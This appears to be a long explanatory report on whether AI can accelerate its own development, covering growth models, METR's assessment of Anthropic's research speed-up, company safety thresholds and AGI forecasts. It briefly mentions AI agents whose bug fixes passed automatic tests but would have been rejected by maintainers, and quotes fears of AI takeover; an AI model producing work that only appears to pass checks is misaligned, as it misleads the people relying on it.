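Progress can also depend on having more chips for training. Some improved methods save little in small models and a great deal in large ones, as the lower figures for small models in the table of estimates suggest. If most future ideas are like that, AI could discover excellent algorithms but have to wait years for the hardware to make them worthwhile. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern, which is that companies expected more chips every year and so had little reason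 to look for methods suited to a fixed supply. If so, automated researchers with no new chips might look for such methods and find them.

AI is likely to improve some parts of its own development much sooner than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare types of research by how cheaply an AI agent can test changes. Instructions for an existing model are easy to test, so agents can improve them by trial and error. Improving a model's basic training is harder, because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

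When AI helps with only some parts of AI development, progress can speed up and then slow down. Suppose building a model has two necessary stages, each costing $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Even if AI then made that stage free, the developer would save only another $500,000. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

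How fast AI improves also depends on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for models that infer the future from past growth. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, as before. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but the same process takes about 75 months, because each extra researcher speeds up the work less.

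In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from experiments with groups of AI agents that larger groups finish many problems sooner, but their ability to solve harder problems soon stops growing. Better coordination could change this, and Naam concedes that the data are sparse. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* likewise predicts that adding agents and computing to a problem will bring more repetition and waste. It adopts Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", by which progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder.

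Data could be another limit, particularly outside software. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' plan, in which AI first automates its own research, where computers can check much of the work and experts are readily available. The AI then invents a way to learn from as few examples as people need, and uses it to master other jobs. Inventing that method may require a new kind of AI, since today's models need far more examples than people do.

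If that step proves difficult, the loop could accelerate without affecting most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that other work requires, and they think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. But narrow research might produce an AI that learns efficiently in unfamiliar situations, and the broad abilities could then catch up quickly.

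### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad brings several of these doubts together in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim of an intelligence explosion is extraordinary, because it requires growth to keep accelerating over a vast range, and that its defenders haven't given strong enough evidence for it. He offers several reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest necessary part, and physical resources are finite. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady gains at tasks such as chess.

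Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have since defended the possibility of an explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and their economist colleagues accept that ideas get harder to find and build this into their model. They show that automation can overcome it if the feedback is strong enough. Bottlenecks don't change that result in their model, provided that AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The strength of Thorstad's objection therefore depends on how quickly AI will learn the hardest parts of research, and nobody has good data on that.

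Whether steady gains count as diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure skill. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, so skill measured in Elo points grew more slowly than computation. A 500-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 18, so skill measured by those odds grew faster than computation. Neither scale measures how much research a better AI can do, which is what matters for self-improvement.

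It is fair for Thorstad to demand strong evidence for the claim that growth would accelerate almost without end, but the claim that it would accelerate for a shorter time needs much less evidence. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under three years, rather than the five years it would take at a constant pace. Even if the acceleration ended there, it could still be one of the fastest technological changes in history.

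### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration in terms a company could measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each extra point has historically required roughly 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, making algorithms 15% more efficient takes 15% more research effort. In that case, the loop can sustain itself only if an AI that scores one point higher makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

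Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. To reach 15% a point, research productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold between the two. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold rise works out to only 9% a point, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

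This conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, as the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the engineers' figure would exceed it. The benefit of each point also seems to be growing. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the recent past may understate how strong the loop is now.

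Naam is more pessimistic. He estimated in September 2026 that even with fully autonomous AI, the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because improving AI has diminishing returns at every step. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would need to be less than 2 times stronger, but they start from engineers' generous estimates of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those figures in the same calculation gives 2% to 4% a point, which means the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Much of the difference between the two conclusions could therefore come from how far one trusts people's reports of their own productivity.

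Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also fitted an economic model to AI's progress and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that progress had sped up but each unit of it had cost more than the last. Growing budgets could explain both findings, but budgets can't grow faster than the economy forever.

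Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better AI on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

### What a weak loop can do

A self-improvement loop that is too weak to run away can still bring large changes. Suppose an improvement saves a developer 10 days, the developer uses that time to make a second improvement that saves 5 days, and each later improvement saves half as much as the one before. The gains shrink toward zero, but together they save 20 days, twice as much as the first improvement. If each improvement saved 90% as much as the one before, the total would be 100 days.

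In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) studies whether self-improvement would accelerate or slow down using a number similar to a disease's reproduction number. The number depends on how much an improvement in AI helps research, what share of that help survives testing and reaches the next model, and how fast progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones, and if it is below 1, the effects fade. The table gives the results of five simulations that vary only how much AI helps research.

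| Strength of AI's help | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 (the number stays below 1 throughout) | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 (slightly above 1 for a time) | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even in the second row, where the loop never amplifies anything, superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner. AGI's arrival changes by less than three years, because the AI's help has had less time to accumulate. Two people could therefore roughly agree about when AGI will arrive but expect very different things afterward.

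The dates are not forecasts. Burtsev set the 24 years to match a survey of experts, and placed AGI at 50% and superintelligence at 80% of the way to an assumed ceiling. Research gets rapidly harder near that ceiling, which is why going from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years in the first row. A higher ceiling would shorten the times in every row, and a new kind of AI could raise the ceiling.

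In this model, more money or more researchers would speed up progress without changing whether the feedback loop amplifies it. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast the gains can grow. If each improvement leads to one twice as large in the next AI system, and each new system takes six months to develop, the gains can double no faster than every six months, however many researchers there are.

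Several weak loops can add up to a strong one. In another of Burtsev's simulations, three organisations whose loops are each too weak alone share their improvements freely, and they get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that share less take 6.1 years, even though they put in more effort and one of them starts with a loop right at the threshold.

The rest of the economy can form a loop too, since more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and more research. Davidson and colleagues combined such effects in a simple simulation based on recent trends. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated elsewhere, growth in the simulation became infinite within six years. The wider loop runs more slowly than the one inside a software company, because people have to build chip factories and power stations before the money can provide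 more computing power.

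## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends on how much today's AI helps people build its successors. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose figures measure four different quantities and so can look inconsistent.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Figure from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | How much of the company's new code does AI write? | More than 80% (May 2026) |
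| One person's productivity | How much more does a researcher get done with AI than without it? | About 4 times as much, by researchers' own estimates (March 2026) |
| Speed of the whole programme | How much faster do the company's models improve? | About twice as fast as before October 2025 (October 2026) |
| Work with no human help | How much research does AI do entirely on its own? | None in any area the company measured (August 2026) |

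The figures for code and productivity come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR estimated the speed of the whole programme after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data. The figure for unaided work comes from Anthropic's own automation index.

AI can write a large share of a company's code and have almost any effect on the speed of its research. If AI writes 80% of the code and people write as much as they used to, the company produces five times as much code. If the total hasn't changed, people write a fifth as much as they used to, and the company gains only the time they save.

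### Why a large gain in coding can be a small gain overall

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 planning experiments and interpreting results, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The coding then takes 2.5 hours, so the same work takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, and the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

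The example assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. In practice, when code takes less effort to produce, researchers can use more of it in place of other work, for example by running a quick test instead of debating what it would show. Thomas Kwa of METR allowed for this in a July 2026 note. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. That increase could not happen if each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, because researchers limited to twice as much research would need only twice as much code.

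Kwa's simplest formula is:

researcher's output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

The exponent β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and other work stays the same, eight times as much code produces about 2.83 (√8) times as much output.

The overall gain hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The time this frees would bring the overall gain to a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good replacement, researchers would spend 95% of their time coding, so the same eightfold rise would mean that each hour was only 4.2 times as productive, and the overall gain would be a factor of 3.07.

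Research also needs computing power, which coding assistants don't supply. Kwa uses the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough rule that a programme's speed is proportional to researcher speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power fixed, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make the programme 1.77 times as fast. AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the programme's speed.

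The weakest assumption is that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI may use more lines for the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also generate code they would not have written by hand, such as code that reruns all of a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that the amount of real code might have risen only about 2.5-fold. The table applies the two formulas to several cases.

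| Assumption | Increase in useful code | One researcher's output | Speed of the whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code is as valuable as old code | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| The same, and AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 8 | 3.22 | 1.90 |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Rush's suggestion | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.29 |

Kwa's best guess for one researcher is about 2.5, counting only help from coding agents. An eightfold rise in code is therefore consistent with a programme that runs 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast. The range would be wider if it allowed for doubt about Greenblatt's exponents, since nobody knows how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

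### What Anthropic measured in its own work

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company merged. That share later rose to more than 80%. This figure is probably conservative, because the system that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

Code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. Anthropic says the last figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But wordy AI code probably can't explain most of the growth in 2026 because, as Kwa points out, AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

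The fourfold productivity figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, but Claude also does work that would not otherwise have happened. In April it made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody would have spent that long on them, so Anthropic gained the fixes but did not save four years of work.

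Other tests suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

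In a more open-ended project, a group of Claude agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

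Anthropic also tested research judgment directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every win counted equally, always following Mythos Preview would be better than following the researcher only if the researcher chose poorly more than two-thirds of the time.

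Anthropic reports that human review of code written by Claude is now also a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

Anthropic's automation index measures how much of the company's research and development AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic builds the index from Slack messages and other internal records, using a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level where Claude "leads" a task, it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That month, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

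The rise from 1% to 26% in six months does not measure how much research has sped up. Claude may have taken over tasks that people already did quickly, while slower tasks still delay the rest. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges two problems with such figures: companies have no standard method for producing them, and an AI may be rating work that AI produced.

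### Can researchers judge their own speed?

The survey of 130 staff relies on their estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. METR tested such estimates in a randomised trial, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

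The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is very weak evidence about AI in late 2026. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. More and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. Their refusal is also some evidence that the tools had improved.

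One finding from the first trial still holds: there is a gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they actually worked. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double their estimate of a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain in productivity is not the same as the company's. If staff really were 12 times as productive, the whole programme would be nearly four times as fast by Greenblatt's rule, well above what METR found when it measured progress directly.

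Anthropic's more formal surveys have also drawn criticism. METR reviewed one that the company had cited in its February 2026 risk report, and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how they were framed.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Time horizons avoid the problem of self-reports by testing the AI itself. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the human working time at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

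The time horizon was about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, down from every seven months before. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because its test had too few long tasks to measure anything higher.

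The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Reliability affects how much time a researcher saves. Suppose a task takes a person five hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes one. If the AI succeeds half the time and the researcher redoes the failures, the task takes the researcher 3.5 hours on average. At an 80% success rate, it takes two.

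A computer also has to be able to score most of the tasks in such tests, and real projects apply stricter standards. In one of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, maintainers of several software projects reviewed code that AI agents had written to fix real bugs, and would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. A longer time horizon is therefore good evidence that researchers can delegate larger pieces of work, but it doesn't show how much faster research as a whole is going.

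### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of the whole research programme is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI did on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

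METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

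Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

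METR had Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that computing power, normally the obvious explanation, did not cause the faster progress. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the faster progress only if its growth had sped up too.

METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is exactly twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that help would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. This leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025. The result is close to the 1.77 that Kwa derived from lines of code, but both calculations have wide margins of error and the match may be partly luck.

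Nearly all of this help came from people using AI as an assistant. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no major shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in this conclusion.

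METR lists reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because:

- some growth rates have risen further in recent months;
- AI is taking over more research tasks, which could speed up progress again;
- the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

It could be too high because:

- causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks;
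- the index consists mainly of verifiable tasks, where models improve fastest;
- Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

The slow start could matter considerably. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than METR measured for those years, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The reliance on verifiable tasks could matter even more for the question of superintelligence, because a lab could double its progress on tasks that a computer can score while making much less on research judgment. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

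Outsiders can't weigh most of this themselves, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the roughly 100 pages METR wrote. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and its staff saw the original data, so its estimate deserves much more weight than a company's account of itself. But the estimate is still one group's judgment of one company, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves.

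A doubled rate also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, which requires r to be greater than 1. Handing its coding to AI could have given Anthropic a large one-off gain, with smaller ones to follow.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy that requires stronger precautions when its models reach certain thresholds. In 2025, it split its threshold for AI research into two, one for models that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for models that can dramatically speed up AI progress. It later used a doubling of the pace of progress as its benchmark. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that AI was nowhere near producing a sustained doubling of the company's own pace, and that the gains were mostly in engineering.

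In its August risk report, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which also read a private version, concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

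Anthropic's threshold for sharply accelerated progress applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. In an amended securities filing on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic treated the threshold as met solely "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the filing, says that Anthropic may soon reach the threshold and that the company had not identified any existing model as over it. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly.

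Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed, judging by METR's report and the wording of the policy. The two sides may disagree partly because they are comparing different things. METR's factor of two compares Anthropic's progress with its own past, while the company's benchmark compares progress with AI to progress without it. On METR's central figures, AI's contribution since October 2025 is a factor of about 1.7, short of a doubling. But any help AI was already giving before then would bring the total closer to two, and METR's range of uncertainty extends well past two.

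McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. OpenAI aims to have a model that can do AI research by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is making "strong progress" toward that goal. The goal is about what a model can do, so OpenAI could reach it without showing how much faster its research had become.

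## How much time do forecasters expect between the stages?

OpenAI's target of March 2028 covers only one stage. A few groups try to date all the later stages and estimate the gaps between them. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. Most of the forecasts people quote from it are by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions.

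### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates how fast a leading company's AI gets better at AI research, and records when it reaches five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all of the research, with judgment as good as the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats its median researcher |
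| Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In the December version, the date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on METR's time horizons. The forecasters extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and guess how long those tasks must be before a company no longer needs human coders. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in late 2025. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, the horizon has to double nearly 14 times, which takes until early 2032 at 5.5 months per doubling. If one working year is enough and each doubling takes four months, the date is December 2029. The full model also allows for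 slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up the research, and for each doubling being easier than the last.

Once coding is automated, a company soon runs short of chips for its experiments. Progress in the next phase then depends mostly on how quickly AI gets better at what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

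Once AI does all the research in the model, its taste alone can accelerate progress only if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The ratio r plays a similar role in simpler growth models. In the median case, each doubling of research speed from taste alone would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the others, AI can still reach superintelligence with more chips, but it takes longer.

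The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085. But he predicted faster progress after that, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. He raised the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year from 26% to 30%, and in under three years from 43% to 60%, leaving a 40% chance that it would take longer or never happen.

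Kokotajlo trusted the model's forecast for this transition less than its date for the Automated Coder. He expected little new evidence about the transition within a year, and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than the exact values of the inputs.

### A simpler model

In February 2026 Kwa published a rival model with 8 inputs instead of 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa's main criticism of the larger model was that it depends far too much on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing that one input could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049. For example, 14 doublings of five months each take 70 months. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 39 months. If each takes 10% more, the total is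 140 months.

Kwa's model tracks the share of AI research that AI can do, rather than time horizons. Suppose AI can do a third of the work in January 2026, so the ratio of automated to human work is 1 to 2, and every tenfold increase in effective compute doubles that ratio. Reaching 99%, a ratio of 99 to 1, takes between seven and eight doublings. Kwa estimates that computing power is growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year and AI would reach 99% in late 2032. These values are within Kwa's ranges, and the result is close to the model's median, although the actual model lets both growth rates change.

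The model deliberately makes the cautious assumption that AI never automates all of the work and people have to do the rest. Even so, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it doesn't estimate how long AI would take to get from automated research to superintelligence.

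### Three revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts three times, each time toward earlier dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept up the fast trend. He also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

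The August revision changed the dates only slightly but changed the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and now relied mostly on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and would happen by May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as the authors estimated by adjusting the results of Anthropic's staff surveys, it would reach 19 in November 2027.

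Kokotajlo found it striking that extrapolations of time horizons, coding speed and revenue all gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have leaned toward values that confirmed their views.

METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger change in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the report implies AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything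 will arrive before 2028.

They tried several ways of extrapolating:

- Continuing the recent rate of improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher.
- Continuing the rise in Anthropic's automation index gives late 2027.
- Continuing the rise in productivity that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. Requiring them also to match a smaller speed-up in May gives a later date.

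Most of these methods rely on evidence from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Filtering the simulations also doesn't fix the model that produced them. If that model gave what happened less than a 4% chance, something in it may be wrong, even in its fastest runs. The forecasters published five days after METR did and say they have no firm explanation for the error. Their new dates deserve some weight because the forecasters had committed to later ones, but the dates are a quick reaction to a report whose strongest evidence is secret.

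Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the same evidence, reached a less extreme conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano, whose arguments for gradual progress once made him a leading opponent of Yudkowsky, has become more alarmed than either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. The magazine calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such dangers are more likely a few years away.

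### Forecasts from other starting points

Shane Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and great symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In September 2026, CNA reported that he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. By late November, he had raised his estimate to a provisional 65% chance before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

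Legg's estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI differs most clearly from the AI Futures Project's. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, he would expect full AGI between 2031 and 2034. In its November forecast, the project considers it quite possible that AI will go from a good assistant to better than top experts at virtually everything in little more than a year.

Demis Hassabis defines AGI as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces his forecast from five to ten years away in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026, to 2028 or 2029 later that year. He has said that learning from experience, memory and consistency are still unsolved problems. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take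 AI more seriously, so his dates should be treated with some caution.

Surveys have given much later dates, and their results depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for full automation of every occupation was 2116, although a machine that could do every task better could presumably do every job. Respondents also gave different answers depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most of them hadn't thought much about the question.

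In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report forecasts from a more recent panel that includes AI scientists, company staff and policy researchers. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The average forecast for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, was 23%. This isn't strictly a probability, because panelists estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose that description. Someone sure that a quarter of the panel would choose it would give nearly the same answer as someone who saw a one-in-four chance that everybody would.

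One of the panel's forecasts already looks too slow. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI has since solved or helped to solve two of them. Naam notes OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, disclosed in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. These results are a reason to expect earlier dates mainly where a computer can check the answer.

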